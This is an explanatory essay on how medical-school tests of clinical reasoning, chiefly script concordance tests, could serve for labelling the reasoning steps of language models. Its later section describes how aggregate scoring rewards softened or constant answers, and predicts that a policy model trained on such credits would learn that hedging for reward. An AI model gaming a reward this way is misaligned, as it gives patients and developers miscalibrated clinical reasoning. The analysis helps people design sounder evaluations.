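# Medical Tests of Clinical Reasoning as Models for Labelling the Reasoning Steps of Language Models

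## Step labels and the trouble with marking clinical reasoning right or wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers mark that reasoning to check the models and to train them. A step label is a mark given to one step in the chain rather than to the final answer. Most methods for producing step labels were developed for mathematics, where a step either follows from the last one or does not. Clinical reasoning, the thinking that takes a doctor from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and a plan, is harder to mark this way because two good doctors can weigh the same blood test differently.

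Before language models existed, medical schools already had to grade students on clinical reasoning for which experts accept more than one path. They have built several instruments to do this: script concordance tests, key-feature problems, and rubrics for written reasoning. How useful these are for labelling a model's reasoning depends on what a step label is and where the usual kind fails for clinical reasoning.

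### Marking the answer and marking the steps

A grader can check only the final answer, which researchers call outcome supervision, or every reasoning step, which they call process supervision. Outcome supervision takes little work when an answer key exists, but it marks a solution correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in grade-school arithmetic. The rates of wrong answers were nearly equal. Among solutions with a right answer, however, about 12% contained a wrong step when the team trained the model directly on final answers, compared with under 4% for the best method that used feedback on steps. Scoring models trained only on final answers also learned to identify wrong steps, though the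 team suspected that this might be specific to the dataset.

A verifier is a model that scores reasoning steps. When developers use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs, they call the verifier a process reward model, and the model whose reasoning it scores is the policy model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on 800,000 human step labels and used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics. The pick was right 78.2% of the time, and a verifier trained on final answers did clearly worse. To score a whole solution they multiplied together the probabilities that each step was correct, so that five steps at 0.9 each give 0.59, and a single step at 0.2 among them drags the total down to 0.13. (Some researchers use "process reward model" for something else, a model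 that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given step, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out. A step can be unsound and still leave that chance high.)

Steps are usually labelled either correct or incorrect. Lightman and colleagues also allowed a neutral label for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea, though they later counted these as either correct or incorrect. Very often the annotator marks only the first error. If that error is at step *j*, the label *c*ₜ is 1 (correct) for every step *t* before *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 0 (incorrect). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why annotators stop there in *ProcessBench*, a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions. If a step computes *x* = 2 where it should be 3, and the algebra after it is flawless, whether the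 later steps count as correct depends on the annotator's judgment.

Labels come from three main sources. People can read the chain and mark its steps. A program can cut the chain after a step, have a model finish it many times, and label the step by whether the completions reach the known right answer, as in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). Or a judging model, usually a strong general-purpose one, can mark the steps when prompted.

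*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that verifiers trained on human labels were best at finding errors on ProcessBench, despite using the least data, followed by those trained on a judging model's labels and then those trained on labels from sampled continuations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to label a step by sampling. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct final answer, and the "soft" label is the share that do. If six of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. Both labels depend on the final answer, and that dependence causes problems in medicine.

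### An invented case

The following case is invented. A 62-year-old becomes breathless five days after hip surgery. A language model reads the notes and reasons in five steps:

1. The possible causes are pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure.
2. The chest X-ray is clear, which makes pneumonia less likely.
3. The D-dimer is raised, which makes embolism much more likely.
4. The next step is to order a CT angiogram.
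5. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases as it breaks clots down. Surgery alone also raises D-dimer, and step 3 does not account for this. A CT angiogram is a scan that uses an injected contrast dye to show the arteries. The dye can harm weak kidneys, and the model orders the scan without checking kidney function, although its diagnosis is correct.

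Outcome-based labelling marks every step as correct. Labelling by sampled continuations would very probably do the same, because a chain that has put embolism at the top of its list will nearly always end at embolism, whether or not it includes a kidney check. Human annotators might do no better with instructions written for mathematics. Uesato and colleagues told theirs to mark the first step that either stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Step 4 meets neither condition. An annotator who faults step 3 stops there under the first-error convention, and so does not mark the missing kidney check separately.

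### Where the convention strains

Reasoning steps can be hard to label in mathematics too. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level training and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the items because no three of up to five annotators could agree. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. Conventions for what counts as an error also differ. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that flags the first unjustified step, even if it is true, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it damages the solution. But once two mathematicians have agreed on a convention, a dispute over a step normally has an answer that they can find with enough work. It is much less clear that the clinical dispute over step 3 has one.

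The trouble with step 3 is one of degree. A clinical finding rarely proves anything; it raises or lowers a probability. The amount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the patient has the disease than if not. The rule is

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

*Diagnostic value of D-dimer in screening for deep vein thrombosis*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies of patients after joint replacement, gives an example of how a D-dimer result changes the probability of a clot in the leg. If the probability is 20% before the test, a positive result raises it to about 57% and a negative one lowers it to about 7%. The positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.33, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 5, which would make "much more likely" a fair description.

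Other published figures would not. *Serum D-dimer should not be used in the diagnosis of venous thromboembolism*, on patients after knee replacement, cites a sensitivity above 95% (the share of people with a clot who test positive) and a specificity of 30.5 to 36.5% (the share of people without one who test negative). These give a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.4 or 1.5, which raises a 20% probability only to 26 or 27%. The review *Assessment of Hypercoagulability After Orthopedic Trauma Surgery Using Coagulation Biomarkers and TEG/ROTEM* reports that 92 to 100% of hip and knee replacement patients remain above the usual threshold six weeks after the operation, so a positive result can multiply the odds by no more than about 1.1. A positive result on day five is, if anything, less informative than one at week six, because D-dimer typically peaks in the first week after surgery, according to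 *Inflammatory Biomarkers Following Orthopedic Surgery*.

Part of the spread probably comes from studies using different cut-offs for a "raised" result, and leg clots are not the same as lung clots. Still, an annotator who can only choose "correct" or "incorrect" cannot record that the model changed its estimate in the right direction but by too much, or how certain it is that the change was too large. The starting probability is also debatable. *Postoperative D-dimer–based Screening for Venous Thromboembolism after Total Hip Arthroplasty* gives the rate of symptomatic embolism after joint replacement as about 0.2 to 1%, but this patient is already breathless, and doctors will differ on how much that raises the probability.

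Competent doctors sometimes disagree about the same answer or reasoning step. HealthBench is a large set of health conversations in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, had physicians independently mark 5,763 steps of medical reasoning as erroneous or not. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, which gives a kappa of 0.69 after correction for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but it probably overstates how well physicians would agree on errors a model makes by itself, because the researchers planted the errors in those chains, and planted errors ought to be easier to spot.

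Some of this disagreement comes from how cases are written, and more detail would remove it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted for only about 3% of the variance, though, so careful writing would leave most of the disagreement in place. For what remains, *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on judging how urgent a patient's problem is, cites a growing literature against always reducing expert disagreement to one gold label, since several judgements may be defensible.

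The same goes for plans. Either a CT angiogram or a ventilation-perfusion scan can confirm an embolism. The ventilation-perfusion scan compares air flow with blood flow in the lungs and needs no contrast dye. Choosing it is not an error just because the answer key lists the CT angiogram. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore drop the requirement that each step follow strictly from the last. They instead require each inference to be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, and they credit any valid route that covers the required decisions.

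A correct diagnosis can also rest on bad reasoning. *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that identified rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, though medical experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. This is one study of one disease, but labels derived from the final answer would miss nearly all of that faulty reasoning. In one MedPRMBench example, a deliberately corrupted reasoning chain includes an invented blood result at step 5, relies on it at steps 8 and 9, and still arrives at the correct tumour.

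Omissions are harder to catch than any of this. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that for most leading models about 90% of medical reasoning steps agree with established knowledge, but completeness scores are only 70 to 80%. A model can get every written step right and still leave out the one that mattered. Because the annotator can't mark a step that isn't there, the mark in the invented case has to go on step 4, a sensible order for a scan, and only an annotator who already expects a kidney check will put it there. Even a verifier that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained on medical errors missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites.

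### Three instruments from medical education

The script concordance test assesses judgments about how far a new finding should change belief in a diagnosis. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe the format in *Script Concordance Tests*. The examinee reads a vignette, which is a short written patient case, and then a three-part item. The item gives a possible diagnosis, a new finding, and a scale from -2 to +2 for rating how much less or more likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Experienced clinicians answer the same questions separately, and their answers form the scoring key, with some credit for minority views. Steps 3 and 4 of the invented case convert into such items almost word for word. Step 4 is also close to the guidelines' own sample item, which concerns a CT scan for suspected embolism in an elderly patient with slightly impaired kidneys.

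Key-feature problems test the critical steps in resolving a case, where errors are likely or have serious consequences. Examiners choose these steps, called key features, in advance and mark nothing else, so a student earns no points for thoroughness on the easy parts. In the invented case, the kidney check is an obvious candidate for a key feature, while step 2 might go unmarked.

With a rubric, the examiner rates the reasoning as a whole against written descriptions of better and worse work. For diagnosis, the main question is whether the reasoning compares the candidate conditions soundly. The examiner checks whether the differential diagnosis, a usually ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, contains the right conditions and whether the evidence supports the ranking. This exposes a fault in the invented chain that is easy to miss when checking one step at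 a time. Heart failure appears in step 1, and no later step gives a reason against it or keeps it as a possibility, but this omission doesn't make any single step wrong.

### What makes a mark trustworthy

Educators treat a mark as a measurement and have standard ways to check its quality. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between those tested. High agreement doesn't guarantee reliability, because two examiners who pass every candidate agree perfectly but don't distinguish between candidates. Step labels can fail in the same way if annotators mark nearly every step as correct and the few errors they do mark depend largely on who did the labelling.

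Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A reliable score can lack it. For example, if raters consistently favour long, fluent explanations, their marks will be stable but will measure fluency. A language model's written chain may also not reflect what produced the answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their rubric to "expressed clinical reasoning", the reasoning visible in the response, and make no claim about the model's internal process. They also say that nobody has yet tested the rubric for agreement between raters or for construct validity.

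The third idea, case specificity, is the finding that a person's success on one case only weakly predicts success on another. It has shaped medical examinations for decades. A student who handles a breathless patient well may do badly with a patient who has chest pain, so Fournier and colleagues tell test writers to sample situations broadly. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the error variance was at the level of the individual item. They see a similar pattern in HealthBench, where the identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variance in labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder mixes real differences between the replies with inconsistency among the graders.

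The older finding matters more for labelling. Five labels on the breathless patient all come from one case, so they give little evidence of how the same model would reason about another.

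## How a script concordance item turns expert disagreement into partial credit

The script concordance test is based on script theory. According to this theory, a clinician's knowledge of a disease forms a network, an "illness script", that links the disease to the conditions that favour it, the findings it usually produces and the actions it requires. *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge* (Charlin, Tardif and Boshuizen, 2000) gives the example of a script for acute sinusitis in the cheek. The script has a slot for each feature, such as the location of the pain, and each slot has a range of acceptable values. Pain just below the eye is the default value. The doctor assumes it until something contradicts it, and finding it supports the diagnosis most strongly. A dull pressure over the cheek also fits but adds less support. A bloody discharge from the nose does not fit, so the doctor drops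 sinusitis and starts to consider cancer of the sinus. On this account, much of diagnosis consists of judging whether each new finding strengthens or weakens a few active scripts.

Doctors build their scripts partly from the patients they happen to have seen, so no two doctors have quite the same ones. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, use this to explain why experts often approach similar problems differently. Charlin and colleagues used the theory to explain a different puzzle. On the usual tests of clinical competence, experienced clinicians did little better than students and sometimes worse. Their suggestion was that those tests mostly measured how many facts a person knew, whereas experience mainly improves how the facts are organised. A fairer test would supply a hypothesis and a finding, and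 have people judge what the finding does to the hypothesis. Charlin and other co-authors published a forerunner in 1998, the diagnosis script questionnaire, and described the script concordance test itself in 2000. (Scripts had first entered medicine through attempts to build diagnostic systems in artificial intelligence, according to Custers (2015), in *Thirty years of illness scripts*.)

### The parts of an item

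An item opens with a vignette of a few sentences that leaves at least two diagnoses or plans open. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for educators, gives the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks and feels well between them. A few questions follow, usually three, and each has three parts: a diagnosis, introduced by "if you were thinking of"; a new finding, introduced by "and then you were to find"; and the scale from -2 to +2, on which the examinee marks how the finding affects the diagnosis. For the woman with vertigo, one question pairs transient ischaemic attacks, which are brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply, with a history of high blood pressure. Another pairs Ménière's syndrome, a disorder of the inner ear, with the recent removal of a skin lesion.

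The skin lesion is presumably there to draw an answer of 0. On a diagnostic question, 0 means that the finding makes the diagnosis neither more nor less likely, which is the same as a likelihood ratio of 1. Fournier and colleagues warn that 0 is not meant for examinees who have no opinion. They add that novices find it hard to use properly, because it takes experience to say with confidence that a finding doesn't matter. The scale has no option for "I don't know", so an examinee who is unsure has to guess.

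Questions about investigations and treatments have the same three parts, with a plan in place of the diagnosis. The test writer must choose whether the scale rates the plan's usefulness or its balance of risk and benefit. If the plan is the CT angiogram from step 4 of the invented case, and the new finding is that the patient's kidneys are weak, 0 is a reasonable answer on the usefulness scale, because the scan would show a clot just as well as before. On the risk-benefit scale, which runs from contraindicated to indicated, the answer should be below 0, so only this version would reveal what was wrong with the chain. Because the scale changes with the kind of judgment, the questions attached to one vignette are generally all of one kind.

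Test makers word the ends of the scale differently. On a diagnostic question, Fournier and colleagues label +2 "very likely", and Lubarsky and colleagues prefer "certain or almost certain". Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, use "much more likely". "Very likely" and "certain" describe how probable the diagnosis is after the new finding, whereas "much more likely" describes how much the finding raises that probability. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of a diagnosis from 1% to about 9%, which makes the diagnosis much more likely but still unlikely. A step in a chain of reasoning is usually a claim about such a change, so Wan and colleagues' wording seems better for step labels, and the worked example below uses it.

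Each item supplies both the hypothesis and the finding, so Lubarsky and colleagues concede that it is in a sense misleading to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning. It tests how people interpret data, but not how they come up with hypotheses or decide what to look for. In the invented case, an item could check how the model interpreted the D-dimer, but not whether the model would have thought of the kidneys, because an item about the kidneys has to mention them. An item also could not detect that heart failure had disappeared from the model's list.

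### Scoring against a panel

The panellists take the test under the same conditions as the examinees, and the test makers count their answers. Most tests then use aggregate scoring. The credit for answer *k* is

credit(*k*) = *n*(*k*) / max *n*,

where *n*(*k*) is the number of panellists who chose *k* and max *n* is the number who chose the most popular answer. In the example that Fournier and colleagues give, 15 panellists choose -2, two choose -1 and one chooses 0. An examinee who answers -2 gets 15/15, or 1. An answer of -1 gets 2/15, or 0.13, and an answer of 0 gets 1/15, which the guidelines print as 0.06 although it is nearer 0.07. Nobody on the panel chose +1 or +2, so those answers get nothing. Dividing by the most popular count, and not by the size of the panel, gives every question a maximum of 1 however much the panel disagreed. The examinee's total is the average credit over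 all the questions, multiplied by 100.

This method treats the most popular answer as the best available standard and minority answers as differences of interpretation that may still have clinical value. The standard comes entirely from the panel, so a panel on D-dimer could ignore every published accuracy figure and still produce a valid key. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a key from 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion and not with an external reference. Fournier and colleagues note that the best way to score the test is still disputed.

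Step 3 of the invented case converts easily. The vignette gives the patient's history and the clear chest X-ray, the hypothesis is pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is the raised D-dimer. Suppose that a panel of 15 clinicians, also invented, answers like this:

| | -2 (much less likely) | -1 (less likely) | 0 (no change) | +1 (more likely) | +2 (much more likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
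| Panellists | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The eight who chose 0 might say that surgery would have raised the D-dimer anyway. The six who chose +1 might accept this but still think the result makes embolism more likely. The model wrote that embolism was now "much more likely", which corresponds to +2 and scores 0.125. If it had written "more likely", it would have scored 0.75. Its final diagnosis was right, but that does not affect the score.

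The credits are not probabilities, because they add up to 1.875, whereas the panel's answers divide 53%, 40% and 7%. The credit for an answer chosen by only one panellist also depends on how many votes the leading answer received. Such an answer earns 0.125 here, where the leading answer has eight votes, and about half that in Fournier and colleagues' example, where the leading answer had 15.

Some of the disagreement over step 3 could come from different readings of the question. Nearly everyone with a clot has a raised D-dimer, so the finding is typical of embolism. It is also common after surgery in people who have no clot, so it changes the probability of embolism little. Someone who judges by typicality would lean towards +2, and someone who judges by probability would choose 0 or +1. The anchors refer to likelihood, but Lubarsky and colleagues' guide says examinees judge how typical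 of the script, or how consistent with it, the finding is. It isn't clear which of these examinees do, and Wan and colleagues mention a proposal to find out by having them think aloud. Anyone who used such a panel to label a model's steps would want its instructions to rule out the typicality reading, because treating a finding as strong evidence just because it is typical is a mistake the labels should identify.

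### Rules for writing items

A question on which experts disagree can be a good one in a script concordance test, though it would be a bad one in an ordinary multiple-choice examination. The scoring formula shows why. If all 15 panellists give the same answer, that answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, as in multiple choice. If they spread out evenly, three to each point on the scale, every answer earns 3/3, or full credit, and the question can't separate good examinees from bad ones. The useful questions lie between these extremes, with the panel's answers clustered around a favourite. Fournier and colleagues report that such questions are better than unanimous ones at detecting how experienced an examinee is, while very wide disagreement is measurement noise.

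They still recommend keeping some questions on which the panel agrees, because some clinical problems have settled answers and the test should check whether examinees know them. A stray vote from the panel does little harm. Lubarsky and colleagues describe a study that deleted every panel answer more than two points from the most popular answer. With panels of more than 15 members, the deletions made no significant difference to score reliability. In the invented panel, the lone +2 is exactly two points from the most popular answer, so it would have been kept.

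The guidelines advise having two people write the items together, because larger groups tend to get stuck on wording. The two writers start from patients they have recently seen whose problems had more than one reasonable answer. They list the diagnoses or plans they considered, the findings that would have helped them choose, and some findings that would have made no difference. They try to spread the expected answers over the whole scale, because students who are good at taking exams would notice if most of the best answers were -1 or +1 and answer accordingly. Writers should also produce about 50% more questions than they need. In published studies, test makers discarded about a quarter of the questions on average after checking the answers of panellists and examinees. Discarding questions makes the scores more reliable, but Lubarsky and colleagues caution that it can leave parts of the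 subject uncovered.

Each question must also be independent of the others on the same case. A finding introduced in one question does not carry over to the next, so the examinee starts again from the vignette. Examinees may combine the findings when two questions in a row are about the same plan, so writers alternate between plans, perhaps asking about a CT scan, then a ventilation-perfusion scan, then a D-dimer test. Fournier and colleagues also advise against a case that unfolds in stages, from diagnosis to investigation to treatment. Someone who goes wrong at the first stage is likely to go wrong later for the same reason. The test would then count one mistake several times, although the statistics used in test construction assume that the items are separate pieces of evidence.

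A language model's chain of reasoning is a case that unfolds in stages. In the invented case, the model orders the scan at step 4 because it judged embolism likely at step 3. To label these steps as script concordance items, someone would have to separate them and write the earlier findings into each vignette as facts. Step 4 would then be judged on its own merits even though step 3 was faulty, which does not happen when annotators stop at the first error. However, no item would show whether the steps are consistent with one another. The model could rate embolism as only slightly more likely at one step and treat it as nearly certain at the next without losing credit for either.

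Rival diagnoses raise a similar difficulty. Custers, Valk and colleagues explain in *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* that the standard instructions tell students to set aside any other diagnosis they have in mind. They think it might be more authentic to include the alternatives. In step 2 of the invented chain, a clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia less likely, which also makes embolism more likely if pneumonia was one of its main competitors. An examinee who has put pneumonia out of mind would have less reason to judge embolism more likely.

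### Whether scores rise with experience

If the test measures something that experience improves, more experienced people should score higher, and they generally do. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, tested 70 medical students, 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 47 specialists, whose mean scores were 51.6, 71.2 and 76.7 out of 100. Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability based on how consistently the questions rank the same people, was 0.90 after the team cut the test from 90 questions to 70. A test of plain facts might also have shown the large gap between students and residents, since most students know little about radiation oncology.

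Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, made a harder comparison in general medicine. At an Australian medical school, they gave 40 questions to 105 final-year students, 19 junior doctors training in general practice and 13 experienced general practitioners. The students averaged 64.9, the junior doctors 68.4 and the general practitioners 70.4. The difference between students and general practitioners was statistically significant, but the junior doctors did not differ significantly from either group. In five cohorts of students followed from third year to fourth, the final year, the mean score rose from 64.0 to 68.9, about half a standard deviation.

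The gain over a single year of medical school was therefore almost as large as the gap between final-year students and doctors with at least five years in practice. Familiarity with the test may partly explain this. The students had sat practice papers and the result counted towards their degree, whereas the doctors were volunteers with nothing at stake. At another Australian university, sixth-year students scored lower than fifth-year students, which Wan and colleagues attributed to the sixth-years having had less practice with the format and sitting a test that did not count. Practice could likewise have raised the scores of Wan and colleagues' own students, who had had an extra year of it by fourth year.

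Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues argue in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that a raw score means something only alongside the mean and spread of the panel's own scores. The panel at the Australian school averaged 79.4, with a standard deviation of 10.8. The average final-year student scored about 1.3 standard deviations below the panel's mean, and the average general practitioner about 0.8 below. Part of this gap may have little to do with reasoning. The panellists were specialists in the subjects tested, and none of them could get zero on a question if their own votes stayed in the key when they were scored.

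The same caution applies to *Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents’ Clinical Reasoning*, in which 68 residents from three training programmes answered 59 questions. The senior doctors who supplied the scoring key scored significantly higher than residents in each of the first three years. Residents' scores did not differ significantly from one year of residency to another, and the six fourth-year residents did not differ significantly from the senior doctors. A test can evidently separate its panel from trainees in their first three years without distinguishing first-year trainees from third-year ones.

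Reliability also varies widely. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 across the test papers in Wan and colleagues' study of score progression. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* reports an alpha of only 0.31, compared with 0.92 for another written test that the same students took. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the other test scored at least half marks on the script concordance questions, as did 91% of those who failed it. The paper advises against using the format for pass-or-fail decisions at that stage of training.

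### Whether credit goes to good reasons

Even a score that rises with experience might reward people who reach the favoured answer for bad reasons. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) checked whether this happens. They had 209 medical students take short online tests, with 38 questions in total, and write down their reasons for each answer before marking the scale. Wan then compared the students' explanations with the panel's reasoning. The reasoning was sound for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit and for 696 of the 700 that earned partial credit. It was faulty for 312 of the 315 that earned no credit.

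The partial-credit figure, 99.4%, is the most directly relevant to step labels. It suggests that students who gave a minority answer had nearly always reasoned in a way the experts could accept, and had not simply missed the most popular answer by a point.

But such close agreement warrants some suspicion. The paper doesn't mention a second person coding the explanations. Before the test, the team also rewrote or discarded any question on which the panel's answers split into two groups or scattered across the scale. Those are the questions on which credit seems least likely to reflect the quality of the reasoning. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier think-aloud study of paediatric trainees that did find faulty reasoning behind creditable answers and sound reasoning behind weaker ones.

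In one of the team's own questions, a 45-year-old man has had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and antacids relieve it. Students had to say whether this made an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach, more or less appropriate. The panel's most common answer was -2, because the procedure is invasive and he had none of the signs that would justify it. Many students assumed that the pain kept coming back, chose +1 or +2, and received no credit. The paper classes these answers as sound reasoning that went without credit. It counts only three such answers in the study, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that a significant number of students made the assumption. The vignette had left out necessary context, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the same kind of omission was behind some of the physicians' disagreements in HealthBench. The team added a sentence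 saying that the man had never had a similar pain before.

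## Where script concordance scoring goes wrong

Adding one sentence fixed the endoscopy question, but the script concordance test has other faults, in its scale and scoring key, that better vignettes would not fix. The fault with the clearest consequences for training a model is that people can raise their scores by changing how they use the scale, without understanding the patient any better.

### Marks for avoiding the ends of the scale

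Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed the answers to a previously published test. The figures here are from Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018), *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items*. The test had 40 questions, and the examinees averaged 49.5%. When Lineberry and colleagues changed every -2 answer to -1 and every +2 to +1 and rescored the test, the average rose to 69.2%. A hypothetical examinee who answered 0 to every question would have scored 57.6%, better than most of the real examinees. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that aggregate scoring "cannot be recommended".

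One explanation is that the rules for selecting questions, combined with a statistical artefact of the format, give the ends of the scale less expected credit than the middle. This is partly because panellists who roughly agree tend to choose neighbouring points, so a middle point can pick up stray votes from both sides, but -2 and +2 can do so from only one. Test writers also look for questions that leave some disagreement. This tends to rule out findings strong enough to push most of a panel to the end of the scale, because such findings often push the whole panel there.

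An invented test of three questions shows the effect. Fifteen panellists answer each question, and aggregate scoring turns their votes into credit.

| | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, votes | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 1, credit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2, votes | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Question 2, credit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Question 3, votes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
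| Question 3, credit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |

Someone who answers 0 throughout earns 0.5, 1 and 0.5, or 67%. Someone who reads the cases and answers -2, +2 and +2 earns 1, 0.17 and 0.38, or 51%. If that person answered -1, +1 and +1 instead, the score would rise to 94%. The difference of 43 percentage points comes only from the strength of the answers, since their directions are the same.

Question 2 also gives partial credit to two contradictory answers, 0.5 for "less likely" and 0.83 for "more likely". This is one form of the logical inconsistency in the key that Lineberry and colleagues list among their objections to aggregate scoring.

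If a developer used these credits to reward a policy model, training would make a wording more frequent when it scored higher than the model's other attempts. The strong answer doesn't score higher than the soft one on any of the three questions, so the model would come to write "more likely" where it used to write "much more likely", whatever habits it started with. It could learn this before it learned any medicine. If it couldn't tell whether a finding like the one in question 3 counted for or against the diagnosis, it would get a guaranteed half-mark for answering 0 and the same on average for guessing between -1 and +1, so it would gain nothing by choosing a direction.

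Softened reasoning might look like an improvement because it sounds prudent. It would do harm when a finding should settle the question, such as a clot visible on the CT angiogram. A whole panel would presumably choose +2 there, but a test with few unanimous questions would give the model few chances to learn when strong wording is right. These are predictions from the arithmetic, not experimental results.

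### How far the defenders answered the criticism

The argument continued in the journal *Medical Education*. In *Scoring the Script Concordance Test*, Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) called the matter "not a black and white issue". The critics replied in a 2014 letter titled "strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence". The defenders later made a more substantial contribution by running the critics' thought experiment on their own data.

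Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, object that the 2013 figures came from a single test with a panel of only eight, when a stable key needs about 15. They calculated what an examinee would score by answering 0 to every question on three published tests with panels of at least 15.

| Test | Examinees' mean | 0 throughout | Random guessing |
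|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

The strategy would not have beaten the average examinee on any of these tests, so the most striking claim of 2013 does not hold for them. The team also found no sign that real examinees used it. But the strategy did far better than guessing. If the pass mark were two standard deviations below the mean, a common choice, an examinee using it would have passed in radiation oncology and neurology. In radiation oncology, that examinee would also have scored slightly higher than the average medical student, who scored 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues, who helped to develop the test, call their finding a significant threat to its validity.

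Their data also show which answers earn the most marks. The panel's most common answer was -2 or +2 on only 15 to 29% of the questions in each test, and 0 on 24 to 29%. Experts do sometimes give strong answers, though. In general surgery, the panellists chose an end of the scale 32% of the time and the residents 25%, so a resident who avoided the ends altogether would have moved further from the experts.

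In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on the study, Custers (2018) describes a more realistic way to exploit the scale. A weak student could answer the few questions they felt sure of and put 0 for the rest, which would score higher than answering 0 throughout. A policy model might well learn the same strategy during training, since it doesn't have to treat all questions alike.

Avoiding the extremes of the answer scale can raise scores even when the panel is large enough. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) used a panel of 16 physicians in lung and intensive care medicine. Avoiding the extremes raised the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation on each of two sets of questions. The advantage disappeared in hypothetical tests where the panel's most popular answer was an extreme on half the questions.

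Wan and colleagues tried this remedy in real examinations. In 2012, before they balanced the questions, softening would have raised the scores of the weakest tenth of third-year students from 50.2% to 55.6%, though it made no significant difference to the weakest fourth-years. A fourth-year student could have passed by answering 0 to every question. From 2013 the school chose questions so that the favourite answer was extreme in about half of them. Answering 0 throughout then scored between 14 and 35%, a clear fail. Softening lowered the scores of the weakest tenth in all eight later papers, significantly in seven.

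Balancing the questions this way removes the reward for caution, but it can reward choosing the same extreme answer every time. Wan and colleagues report the average credit for each point on the scale, which is the score an examinee would get by always choosing that point. In the 2013 third-year exam, always choosing 0 would have scored 14%, and always choosing -2 ("much less likely") would have scored 47%, close to the 49.5% averaged by the weakest tenth of students. The exam balanced extreme answers against middle ones, but -2 was the panel's most common answer on 15 questions and +2 on only five. A student would have had to guess this, but a policy model could learn it from thousands of rewards based on such a key. Anyone planning to train a model with one would therefore want to first compute the score for every constant answer and for simple habits such as softening.

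Lubarsky and colleagues tried removing questions for which the panel's most common answer was 0. In radiation oncology, once those questions made up less than 7% of the test, answering 0 throughout gave a score more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the test lost little reliability. But the test would then hardly check whether examinees recognise an irrelevant finding, and the team considers that check one of the format's unique strengths. Custers adds that students would soon notice that 0 was rarely the best answer and start avoiding it.

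### What an answer on the scale measures

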